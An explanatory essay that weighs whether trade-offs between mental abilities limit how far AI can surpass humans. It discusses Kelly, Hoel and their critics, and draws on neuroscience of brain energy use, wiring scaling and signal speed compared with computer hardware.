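# Do cognitive trade-offs limit how far AI can exceed humans?

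## The claim that intelligence meets hard trade-offs

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a mind in 1965 and pointed out that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design machines better than itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Most of the debate since then has been about when such a system might arrive and whether people could control it, but a smaller part has been about whether it can exist at all. A few writers hold that a mind, like an animal or a tool, gains one ability only by giving up some of another. If they are right and humans already have about the best balance available, AI will never be far ahead of humans in all abilities at once.

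### Kelly and Hoel

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the technology magazine WIRED, published the best-known version of this argument there on 25 April 2017. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and answers each with what Kelly calls a heresy. Three of these make up the trade-off argument. One is that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, remembers the exact places of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but is dim in other ways. Another is that no mind, including the human mind, is general-purpose. Kelly supports this with an engineering maxim, "You cannot optimize every dimension", and compares a do-everything mind to a Swiss-army knife, which is passable at many jobs but very good at none. The last of the three is that each dimension is finite. Kelly argues that reasoning presumably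 has a limit, as temperature, space and speed do, and asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

By asking this question, Kelly shifts the burden of proof without meeting it. A limit could lie just above human ability or far above it, and the analogy with temperature is not evidence for either. Kelly himself did not insist that the limit is close to human ability. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, in the version on his website The Technium, lists more than two dozen kinds of mind that would be superior to ours in some way, including one that is like a human mind but faster and one that can clone itself. He predicted "extra-human" machines, which would be outside human experience but not necessarily above it.

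The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued for such trade-offs in a July 2017 blog post, which he later republished with an afterword on The Intrinsic Perspective. He contrasted two views of intelligence. The view he called deistic treats intelligence as a single quantity, with rocks at the bottom and something close to omniscience at the top. The view he called evolutionary, which he favored, holds that every mind suits some small part of the space of possible problems, as a species suits its niche. From this he drew a "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a brain or a network to one thing handicaps it at something else. He borrowed the name from the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems, but said he did not want to rely on the mathematics. By his principle, superintelligence can be defined but not built. He added that even a fairly good generalist would lose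 to specialists that sacrifice some abilities for others.

Part of Hoel's evidence was the AI of the time. Networks trained on one task did badly on another, and in experiments by the games researcher Julian Togelius, no program played well across a full range of computer games. That evidence is now out of date, as Hoel partly grants in the afterword. Single agents now do very well on multiple tasks, and he expects human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But if one system can match people at every kind of task, trade-offs alone cannot explain why progress should stop at that level rather than well below or above it. His argument needs a further premise that puts the limit near human ability.

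### The argument in four steps

Neither essay lays the case out premise by premise. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Every finite mind faces trade-offs. Past some point it gets better at one thing only by getting worse at another.
2. Humans are already near the best achievable balance.
3. AI faces the same limits on that balance as brains do.
4. So AI cannot exceed humans by much across the board.

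The argument that trade-offs limit how far AI can exceed humans needs three premises: intelligence involves hard trade-offs, humans are already near the best balance, and machines face the same limits. Hoel argues for the first. Kelly hints at the second in his question but doesn't assert it. The third mostly goes unstated, although Kelly applies his maxim to "all things made or born". If humans are far from the best balance, AI can improve on every human ability before any trade-off holds it back. If machines have different limits, we can infer little about those limits from where humans stand.

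Step 1 is the subject of the later sections on trade-offs among mental abilities in people and animals, on the no-free-lunch theorems, and on whether breadth lowers AI models' performance. The sections on brain energy, wiring and physical limits are relevant to steps 2 and 3. Scaling laws and tasks with little room for improvement could make step 4 true even if step 2 or step 3 is false, because AI might share none of the brain's limits and still face diminishing returns or tasks that people already do almost perfectly.

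### Frontiers, ceilings and headroom

Four terms distinguish these possibilities. A *trade-off frontier* is the set of the best combinations of abilities achievable with given resources, where improving one ability means weakening another. A *ceiling* is a level of performance that no system, or no system of a given kind, can exceed. *Headroom* is the distance between present performance, usually that of the best humans, and a ceiling. *Diminishing returns* mean that each further unit of resources brings a smaller gain, whether or not there is a ceiling.

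Suppose a brain's scores on two abilities, x and y, must add up to 10. A balanced brain scores 5 on each, while a specialist might score 9 and 1. Now suppose a machine with more resources has scores that must add up to 100. It faces the same trade-off, since each point gained in x requires losing a point in y, but with 50 on each it beats every possible brain at both.

The machine can do this with a total far below 100. A total slightly above 10 is enough to beat any one brain at both abilities. To beat all brains at once, including one that puts all 10 points into x and another that puts all 10 into y, it needs slightly more than 20. The total needed to beat all brains grows with the number of abilities. With a hundred abilities under the same rule, beating one balanced person still takes a total just above 10, but beating the best specialist in every field takes more than 1,000. So trade-offs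 make it much harder for a single system to surpass every human expert in their own field than to surpass a typical person, and some of the disagreement about superintelligence may come from people making different comparisons.

A ceiling is different from a trade-off. If x is skill at a game in which perfect play scores 12, a machine can beat the best brain by at most 2 points, however large its budget, and a machine that reaches 12 still has 88 points for y. With diminishing returns, no score is out of reach in principle, but a higher score may take more resources than anyone has. If a score rises by one point each time resources double, for example, going from 10 to 20 takes 1,024 times the resources. Finally, a brain that scores 3 and 3 is inside its frontier and could improve at both abilities without giving anything up. Step 2 is in effect the claim that humans are not in that position.

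Even a theoretically ideal mind faces trade-offs. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI earns the highest expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent built for one environment may still do better there, so the best possible generalist would lose to some specialists, as Hoel maintained. But AIXI would also outscore any human on expected reward across all these environments, so step 1 alone does little to support step 4.

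### Kaura's reply

A blogger writing as Kaura replied to both essays in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* (Kaura, 2017). Kaura read Kelly and Hoel as believing that humans have nearly maximised and balanced the relevant abilities, and noted that Kelly gave no positive evidence for this. Kaura conceded that no mind can be unlimited or perfectly general, that improvement might not be exponential, and that silicon might imitate human-style thinking inefficiently. But Kaura argued that a system only has to outdo people at predicting and changing the world, not be best at everything.

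Most of the reply is about where human trade-offs come from. Brains have to limit their energy use, shed heat and fit through a birth canal, and their cortical neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring becomes a problem. Evolution also selected for reproduction in groups, where being likeable can help more than being right. Much of what human minds are good at therefore has no bearing on science or engineering. Kaura argues that Hoel's principle then favours machines, because if abilities do compete for resources, a machine that can drop the biological ones has more resources for the rest.

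A machine might also be able to change its trade-offs to suit the task. If good memory interferes with inventive thinking, a person cannot temporarily reduce their memory, but software could switch components on and off. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay made a similar point, and added that machines can be very fast by human standards even though the speed of light limits them all.

On the claim that specialists beat generalists, Kaura observed that someone has to combine the specialists' outputs. People do this at first, but once the problems become complex enough, it is worth building a generalist that uses those outputs better than people can, and someone will build it.

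This is a better argument against step 3 than against step 2. Birth canals and misfiring neurons are reasons to doubt that the brain's limits carry over to computers but, as Kaura says, knowledge of organic intelligence does not reveal where the necessary trade-offs for artificial systems lie. Kaura expects them to lie far above human ability and Kelly suspects they may be close, but both views are judgements.

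### Speed, copies and quality

A machine could exceed humans in at least three ways, and a limit on one need not limit the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, explains the three ways he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, roughly as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

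The four-step argument is mainly about the quality of thinking, not its speed. A machine with exactly the human balance of abilities, running a thousand times faster, would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours without escaping any trade-off between abilities. Kaura noticed this gap in Hoel's case, since such a system could far surpass people even if the human balance were already optimal. Speed has limits too. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies or the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough, so a very fast thinker would often have to wait for results.

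Extra copies help in different cases from extra speed. *Superintelligence 5* notes that someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. Copies help more when the work can be split into parts. In the example above, two copies that each obey x + y = 10 can specialise, one scoring 10 and 0 and the other 0 and 10. If the work divides cleanly, the pair performs at 10 on both. Human organisations already specialise in this way, so they are the fair comparison. The machine's advantage over them is that a trained digital system can be copied with everything it has learned, whereas each human specialist takes decades to train.

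Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better software, has been growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough in principle to run ten billion instances for each one running today. The trend may not last that long. Still, they consider it unlikely that AI will stall around the human level, at least where many AI systems work together. Speed and copying make a fairly strong case that such collectives won't stall there, but they leave open how much better a single machine's thinking can get.

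### Ranking minds on one line

Saying that AI could exceed humans "by much" assumes some way of measuring the distance. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that a good one exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but the possible goals and environments are very numerous, and there is no natural way to list or weight them. One scoring model might give a system 3.56 for general intelligence, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score. Human level is also a poor standard, in their view, because it shifts whenever machines reach it and favours what humans happen to do well. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional errors that few people would make.

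AI in December 2026 roughly fits that pattern. It has produced a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that one model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the leading models on everyday tasks from their own research organisation, and the models averaged 65%. In a follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six tested met the standard for an employee.

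If minds can't be ranked on a single scale, neither "AI cannot exceed humans by much" nor "AI will be a thousand times smarter" has a definite meaning as stated. Minds can still be compared without a common scale. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, so there is no need to weight the skills to see who is the better player. One commenter objected that the components of baseball are well known and those of intelligence are not. The objection is fair, but in practice one can name the tasks one cares about and compare performance on each.

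If humans keep even one strength, AI will not be superior in every dimension. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think humans will probably keep some strengths for as long as human and machine architectures differ, because of that difference and because of limits in data and optimisation. They do not say that AI must lose one ability to gain another. Their paper therefore gives some support to the modest claim that AI will not beat people at everything, but almost none to the claim that its lead must be small where it does beat them. The paper mainly changes how the trade-off argument has to be made. Defenders of the argument need to say how much improvement is possible beyond the best humans in each ability, and then show that neither one system nor a group of specialised copies could achieve that improvement in many abilities at once.

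## What thinking costs the brain in energy

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its resting energy, or roughly 20 watts. In infants the share is closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). If a clearer signal or an extra neuron takes more energy, and energy is scarce, a brain has to save energy somewhere, so energy use is an obvious place to look for the trade-offs that Kelly and Hoel had in mind. Whether this matters for AI depends on whether computers face the same energy demands and have a similarly limited supply.

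### Where the energy goes

Neurons get their energy from adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that carries energy within cells, and they use most of it to move ions back across their membranes. A resting neuron keeps sodium outside and potassium inside, which maintains a voltage across its membrane. When the neuron fires, channels in the membrane open, sodium flows in, potassium flows out, and the voltage briefly changes. This change in voltage is called a spike, or action potential. A pump in the membrane then pushes the sodium back out, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions.

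When the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the sending neuron releases a chemical transmitter. The transmitter opens channels in the receiving neuron, letting in more sodium that the neuron has to pump out. The sending neuron also has to recycle the transmitter and remove the calcium that triggered its release. Even a neuron that isn't firing uses energy, because ions leak through its membrane and because every cell has to maintain itself, for example by making proteins.

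Estimates of how the brain's energy use is divided between spikes and synapses have changed. *Synapses* (Faria-Pereira and Morais, 2022) describes an early budget for rat cortex that gave spikes nearly half of the total. That budget relied on measurements from the squid giant axon, which wastes energy because sodium and potassium flow in opposite directions at the same time. Mammalian axons waste much less. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the sodium that enters during a spike at only 25% above the theoretical minimum. Later budgets, including the one used in *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), therefore give the largest share to synapses.

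| Budget for grey matter | Synapses | Spikes | Resting voltage | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate, rat cortex | 40% | 47% | 13% | not counted |
| Revised estimate in Faria-Pereira and Morais | 43% | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Jamadar and colleagues | 61% | 9% | 20% | 11% |

Housekeeping, the energy the brain uses for processes other than signalling, is the least certain part of its energy budget. Blocking the sodium pump stops all signalling, but in experiments cited in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, the brain still used about 45% as much energy as it did at baseline. Nobody knows which processes account for most of this remaining use.

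Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest, or around 1 watt. The increase can be larger in a single region. Visual stimulation, for example, raises ATP production in the visual cortex by 12–17%. But the brain uses most of its energy to keep its tissue alive and ready. If energy forces a choice between abilities, it probably does so mainly by limiting how much tissue of each kind an animal evolves and maintains, and much less by limiting what the animal can think about at a given moment.

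### Why precise and fast signals cost more

Neural signals are noisy, partly because ion channels open and close at random. A cell can get a cleaner signal by averaging over more channels, but the energy this takes grows faster than the information it brings. The standard formula for the information a noisy signal can carry, due to the mathematician Claude Shannon, shows why. In its simplest form it is

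*I* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *I* is the information rate in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the signal can follow), and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Suppose a neuron doubles its number of independent channels, which roughly doubles both the ion current and *S*/*N*. If *S*/*N* was 15, the neuron carried 4 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, and now it carries about 5. Twice the energy has bought a quarter more information. Two separate pathways with an *S*/*N* of 15 each, carrying different signals, would have delivered 8 bits for the same energy.

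Real neurons show a similar pattern. In the blowfly's eye, sending one bit across a single chemical synapse takes about 10,000 ATP molecules, while a bit in a photoreceptor, which carries far more information per second, takes between one and ten million. Many weak pathways therefore use less energy than one strong one, provided the information can be divided among them. Even the synapse uses well above the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit.

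Cells also use more energy to respond faster. A cell membrane stores charge, and its voltage can change quickly only if that charge can drain quickly. Faster cells therefore keep more potassium channels open, so more ions constantly leak across the membrane and the pump has to do more work to move them back.

In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) compared the same type of photoreceptor in four fly species. They shone flickering light into intact eyes, measured how much information each cell's voltage carried, and calculated from the cell's electrical properties how much ATP the pump must use. For the blowfly, the calculated ATP use was close to a figure other researchers had obtained from the retina's oxygen consumption.

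In bright light, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* managed about 200 bits per second per cell and the fleshfly about 1,000, but the fleshfly used 25 times as much energy. Across the four species, energy use grew roughly as the information rate to the power 1.7, so doubling the rate would take a little over three times the energy. Niven and colleagues call the exponent preliminary because it rests on only four points. The fleshfly's higher-capacity cell also used about ten times as much energy per bit as the fruit fly's when both ran at the same low information rate. Much of this energy went to keeping the cell ready in the dark, which takes about a fifth of what the cell uses in full daylight.

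Each increase in information rate takes more energy than the last. The measurements show no sign of a maximum rate, but the rising energy use means that evolution can favor stopping at the performance an animal needs. An animal's actual performance may therefore reflect which gains were worth the energy more than what neurons can do.

### Precision and energy in food-restricted mice

While the fly experiment compared species, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single kind of brain gives up precision to save energy. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, they restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 85% of their normal weight, and let a control group eat freely. All the mice ate their fill before each recording, so hunger on the day cannot explain the results. The researchers then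 recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

In the food-restricted mice, the excitatory currents at synapses were 29% smaller, which implies that reversing them took 29% less ATP. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cells were using ATP more slowly. Yet the neurons fired as often as before. Their electrical resistance had risen by 22%, so a given current moved the voltage further, and their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for firing.

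This adjustment made the neurons less precise, because it amplified random voltage fluctuations along with the signal, and the cells fired more often in response to things that would not normally trigger them. Neurons in this part of the cortex typically respond best to lines at a particular angle, and the range of angles that triggered them widened by 32%. A computer could still use the activity of these neurons to tell apart scenes from different environments, but it did worse with similar scenes from the same environment.

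The food-restricted mice also saw less finely. Padamsey and colleagues trained mice to swim towards a striped pattern at one angle and away from one at another. Both groups learned the task equally well, but the food-restricted mice did worse when the angles differed by only 7.5 degrees. The groups did not differ significantly at 10 degrees or at 5, so the behavioural evidence is weaker than the neural evidence.

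Ten days of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the neurons' precision in food-restricted mice. This suggests that the cortex still had the fuel to be precise, but was saving energy in response to a signal that the body's reserves were low.

The effect may also depend on sex. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that female mice lost the same proportion of their weight as males, but their leptin fell by only 28%, compared with 72% in males. Energy use in the females' visual cortex fell by 12% and the selectivity of their neurons by 13%, about half the changes seen in males. Neither change was statistically significant, though a smaller effect in females remains possible. In males, at least, the exchange of precision for energy has been observed, not just inferred from comparing species.

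### The cost of moving information

The brain can use far more energy communicating results than computing them. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex, about 3.5 watts against 0.1. They counted spikes and transmitter release as communication. The ratio depends heavily on which processes count as communication and which as computation. In an energy budget that Padamsey and colleagues cite, excitatory currents at synapses use more than twice as much energy as spikes, so counting those currents as computation would give a much smaller ratio from that budget.

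The imbalance in computer chips can be even larger. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from a review by the chip designer Bill Dally and colleagues. The ratio for a whole AI model is lower, because a well-designed program uses each number many times after fetching it. If each fetch served a thousand additions, moving the data would still take about 65 times as much energy as adding.

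Brains and chips can thus both save energy by doing as much work as possible locally and sending out only the results. Wu and colleagues tested a way to do this based on dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their inputs. They built image-recognition networks in which each unit had several branches that processed inputs separately before combining them into a single output. These networks did about as well as ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, though only a quarter as many units sent signals onward. If a change of layout can save that much communication without hurting performance, some of the energy AI uses today is due to design choices and is not necessary for its level of ability.

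### Energy per neuron

A brain can also use its energy to run more neurons. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. Glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold across these species, while the number of neurons varied 1,213-fold. Biologists had previously assumed that larger brains have larger neurons that each use more energy.

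The average comes to about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain the sum is

86 × 6 = 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts.

This estimate is somewhat above the usual figure of 20 watts. Human neurons use about 6% less glucose than the six-species average, and the brain's oxygen consumption of 49 millilitres a minute corresponds to about 16 watts, so 20 is a reasonable round number. Neurons in the cerebral cortex use more than ten times as much glucose as those in the cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex need about 249 kilocalories a day, nearly half the estimated total.

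On this account, the human brain uses a large share of the body's energy simply because it has so many neurons. Its energy use isn't evidence that human neurons are unusually efficient or that 86 billion is the most a brain could have.

### Did food limit the number of neurons?

Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argued in 2012 that diet limits how many neurons a primate can have. According to *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016), in their model the calories a primate finds in an hour of foraging grow as its body mass to the power 0.526, while the calories its body needs grow as mass to the power 0.75. The hours needed to feed the body therefore grow as mass to the power 0.224, so a primate twice as heavy has to forage about 17% longer. Because there are only so many hours in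 a day to forage, a primate can have a very large body or a very large number of neurons, but not both. Human ancestors supposedly escaped this trade-off by cooking, which gets more energy out of the same food.

Cornélio and colleagues dispute both parts of the argument. They point out that the exponent of 0.526 comes from ten non-human primates that eat mostly plants, whereas early humans ate more meat and fat. They built a similar model in which the calories found per hour do not depend on body size:

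hours × calories per hour = 103 × (body mass without the brain)^0.75 + cost of the neurons

with mass in kilograms and the neurons costing the same 6 kilocalories a day per billion. A 110-kilogram gorilla with 33 billion neurons would need 3,695 kilocalories a day. If it weighed 10 kilograms less it could support 60 billion neurons, about as many as *Homo erectus* is thought to have had, on no more food.

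The same equation shows that neurons add little to the food a person needs. A 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons needs about 3,000 kilocalories a day. Foraging for that much food takes about 12 hours at 250 kilocalories per hour, 6 hours at 500 and 4 hours at 750. Doubling the number of neurons would add 516 kilocalories a day, or about one more hour of foraging at 500 kilocalories per hour.

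As for cooking, Cornélio and colleagues note that brains had been growing for well over a million years before the first strong evidence that humans controlled fire, from about 790,000 years ago. In their experiments, cooking meat did not increase the calories that mice got from it. They add that a comparison of 100 mammal species did not support an older version of the trade-off, in which the brain grew at the expense of the gut.

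In their model, body and brain still draw on the same food, so the trade-off remains. But neurons need little energy relative to body mass, and the result depends mostly on how much food an animal can find in an hour. The model also assumes that foraging success is unrelated to body size. If the model is even roughly right, food alone would not have stopped human brains from growing well beyond their present size. Anyone who thinks humans are near the best achievable balance therefore needs some other reason, such as the width of the birth canal.

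### What carries over to AI

Computers also use more energy when they work with more precise numbers. Moving a 16-bit number takes about twice as much energy as moving an 8-bit one, and developers often run AI models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers to save memory and power, which usually makes the models slightly less accurate. The food-restricted mice made much the same trade-off, but extra precision requires a smaller increase in energy in a digital machine. An analogue signal like a neuron's voltage needs about four times the signal-to-noise ratio, and so about four times the energy, for each extra bit of precision, while a digital machine can store or send each extra bit for about the same energy as the one before.

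AI does not have to share the brain's energy budget of 20 watts. A human forager has to find enough food each day to supply that power, which comes to 0.48 kilowatt-hours over 24 hours. The same amount of electricity costs about 5 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By the calculation above, doubling the supply would take a forager about an extra hour a day, while a data centre would pay another 5 cents.

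AI companies already use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. Nvidia's B200, a high-end AI chip of 2025, draws up to about 1,000 watts, as much as fifty brains. The Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs drew more than 100 megawatts, as much as five million brains. At 100 megawatts, a training run uses as much energy in about two minutes as a human brain uses in its first twenty years. The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was planned to reach about 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, enough for 60 million brains.

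A model does not have to be trained again each time someone uses it, and answering a prompt takes much less energy than training. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in about 43 seconds, less time than most people would need to write a substantial reply. Tasks that AI agents work on for hours take far more energy than a median prompt, so this figure is not evidence that AI is generally more efficient than people.

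Energy still limits AI through electricity costs, grid capacity and the need to remove heat. These most directly limit how many copies can run at once. If a system needed 1,000 watts to do the work of one person, a 1.2-gigawatt site could run at most 1.2 million of them, and fewer once cooling is included. If each needed 20 watts, the same site could run up to 60 million. A company running only a few such systems could instead give each one thousands of times the power a brain uses, whereas no animal could increase its brain's energy supply that much by eating more.

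## Wiring and signal delay in larger brains and larger computers

Even if food did not limit the size of human brains, a larger brain would have to connect more neurons over longer distances. If every unit in a network has its own line to every other unit, *U* units need *U*(*U* − 1) lines, counting each direction separately. A thousand units need 999,000 lines and two thousand need 3,998,000, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the number of lines. The extra wiring takes up space and pushes the units further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. Doubling the number of neurons in a brain therefore may not double what it can do.

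### Why thicker axons do not remove the delay

A neuron sends its signals along an axon, a thin fibre that can run from one side of the brain to the other. Many long axons have a coat of myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. A myelinated axon carries signals at about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of its diameter. Doubling the diameter halves the delay over a given distance but quadruples the axon's volume.

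Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, worked out what this means for a whole brain. Suppose each of *N* neurons sends one long axon of diameter *D* across a brain of width *L*. Together the axons fill a volume of about *N* × *L* × *D*². If they make up most of the brain, this must be about equal to the brain's volume, *L*³, so

*L* = √*N* × *D*

An axon's speed is *B* × *D*, where *B* is the 5 metres per second per micrometre. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the delay:

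*T* = √*N* / *B*

The delay doesn't depend on the diameter of the axons, because thicker axons carry signals faster but also make the brain bigger, so each signal has proportionally further to travel. For the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, the delay is about 20 milliseconds, using a round figure of 10 billion neurons. For a mouse, with 10 million, it is about 0.6 milliseconds. These estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.

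The brain greatly shortens the delay by leaving out most possible connections. Wen and Chklovskii estimate that if every neuron in the human neocortex came close enough to every other to form a synapse, signals would take seconds to arrive. A network wired this way can have only around 10,000 neurons if the delay is to stay at about a millisecond. The brain instead wires neurons densely within small neighbourhoods and sparsely between distant ones, so a signal can still get from any neuron to any other in a few steps.

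### White matter in larger brains

Long axons run mainly through the brain's white matter, while grey matter contains the cell bodies, most of the synapses and the local wiring. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species and found that white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power 1.23, a result that Werbos and Wack (2026) cite in *Beyond scaling*. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, used brain scans of 14 primate species, from galagos to humans, and found a lower exponent of 1.10.

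White matter, the brain's wiring, takes up a larger share of the volume as grey matter increases, but this share grows slowly if the scaling exponent is 1.10 rather than 1.23. When grey matter doubles, white matter increases 2.35 times with an exponent of 1.23 and 2.14 times with 1.10. If a brain starts with equal volumes of the two, white matter's share rises from 50% to 54% with the higher exponent and to 52% with the lower. After a tenfold increase in grey matter, the shares would be 63% and 56%.

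The 95% confidence interval for the primate figure runs from 0.99 to 1.21, so white matter might grow only in proportion to grey. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives an exponent of 1.18 for 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. There may be no single exponent for all mammals, as *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* concludes from a comparison of several groups.

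According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, cortical volume grows as the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents but only 0.97 in primates. Doubling the neurons makes a rodent's cortex about 3.1 times as large, but a primate's only about twice as large. Primates evolved a much more compact way to add neurons, so a limit calculated from rodent brains would have been wrong for primates.

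Larger primate brains save space partly by having fewer long connections. Ardesch and colleagues divided each hemisphere into 50 regions and traced the fibres between them. In the galago, 52% of the possible pairs of regions were directly connected, compared with 31–37% in the great apes, including humans. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of the total in the galago and 60% in humans. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, is also smaller relative to the cortex in larger brains. For each square centimetre of corpus callosum, a galago has 90 square centimetres of cortex and a human has 211.

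Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, found a similar pattern among 138 people. Larger brains had more connections within each hemisphere but barely more between them. Tracing fibres from scans misses some connections and shows others that don't exist, but the size of the corpus callosum, which is easier to measure, supports the same conclusion.

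Humans thus have some of the sparsest long-range wiring of any primate measured, yet they reason best. At least over this range of sizes, the benefits of a larger brain seem to have outweighed the loss of direct connections. It is harder to say how much further a brain could grow before the loss outweighed the benefits.

### Hofman's maximum brain size

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that a primate brain's processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain. His model starts from the volumes of grey and white matter in monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows almost in proportion to the whole brain, as brain volume to the power 0.985, while white matter grows as brain volume to the power 1.241. Hofman extends both curves to larger brains and subtracts them from total brain volume, which leaves the space for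 everything outside the neocortex, such as the cerebellum and brain stem.

This space grows to a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres. It shrinks in larger brains, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres the brain would be all cortex and connections. Hofman infers the peak in processing capacity, which the model does not calculate, from the idea that a brain with ever more cortex and ever less of everything else would become worse at integrating information.

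He cites two other estimates. The first is that the total area through which axons can pass from the folds of the cortex into the white matter would be largest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. The second is from 1995, when Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick modelled how much a brain can process per second given its connections and the speed of its axons. They found the best size to be about twice the present one.

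Hofman's figure assumes that larger brains would keep the same design, which can't be checked in primates because none has a larger brain than ours. The result is very sensitive to the exponent for white matter. If white matter grew as brain volume to the power 1.15 instead of 1.24, starting from the same human brain, the same calculation would put the peak above 9,000 cubic centimetres. The lower exponent that Ardesch and colleagues found would put it higher still. Some animals also have brains with a different design. Werbos and Wack note that the pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human, in a thinner and more folded sheet that lacks one of the usual layers. Nobody knows how well that design would support human-style reasoning.

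Hofman thinks heat and energy would become limits much later. Blood carries away the brain's heat, and a stronger heart and circulation could deliver more blood to a larger brain. Blood vessels take up only about 4% of the human brain's volume. He concludes, citing Cochrane and colleagues, that neither heat nor metabolism alone would stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. He also doubts that the birth canal sets the limit, because primates with larger brains do more of their growing after birth.

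By the 1995 estimate, the human brain is 20–30% below the optimum, so the best brain of our type would process 25–43% more than ours. This is some support for the claim that humans are near a biological limit, but the estimate concerns the amount of processing, not the balance between abilities. It also depends on axons and the general layout of a primate brain, which a machine doesn't have to copy.

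### Signal speed and the speed of thought

Signals in copper cable or optical fibre travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, about 40 million times as fast as in an axon one micrometre thick. During the 20-millisecond delay that Wen and Chklovskii estimate for the human neocortex, a signal in optical fibre travels 4,000 kilometres. Neurons also signal rarely. Hofman cites an estimate that the cortex can support at most about 7 spikes a second per axon on average. At that rate, a one-gigahertz processor completes more than 100 million cycles between two spikes, although a cycle does much less than a neuron that combines thousands of inputs.

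AI models turn only part of this advantage into faster thinking, because chips take time to process signals and pass them on. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, assume that each matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 9 microseconds when many chips share the work. A network of 100 blocks with two multiplications each then needs at least 1.8 milliseconds to process a token (a word or part of a word). This is similar to the 1 to 5 milliseconds a signal takes to cross the neocortex along the fastest axons. A network with fewer blocks would be quicker.

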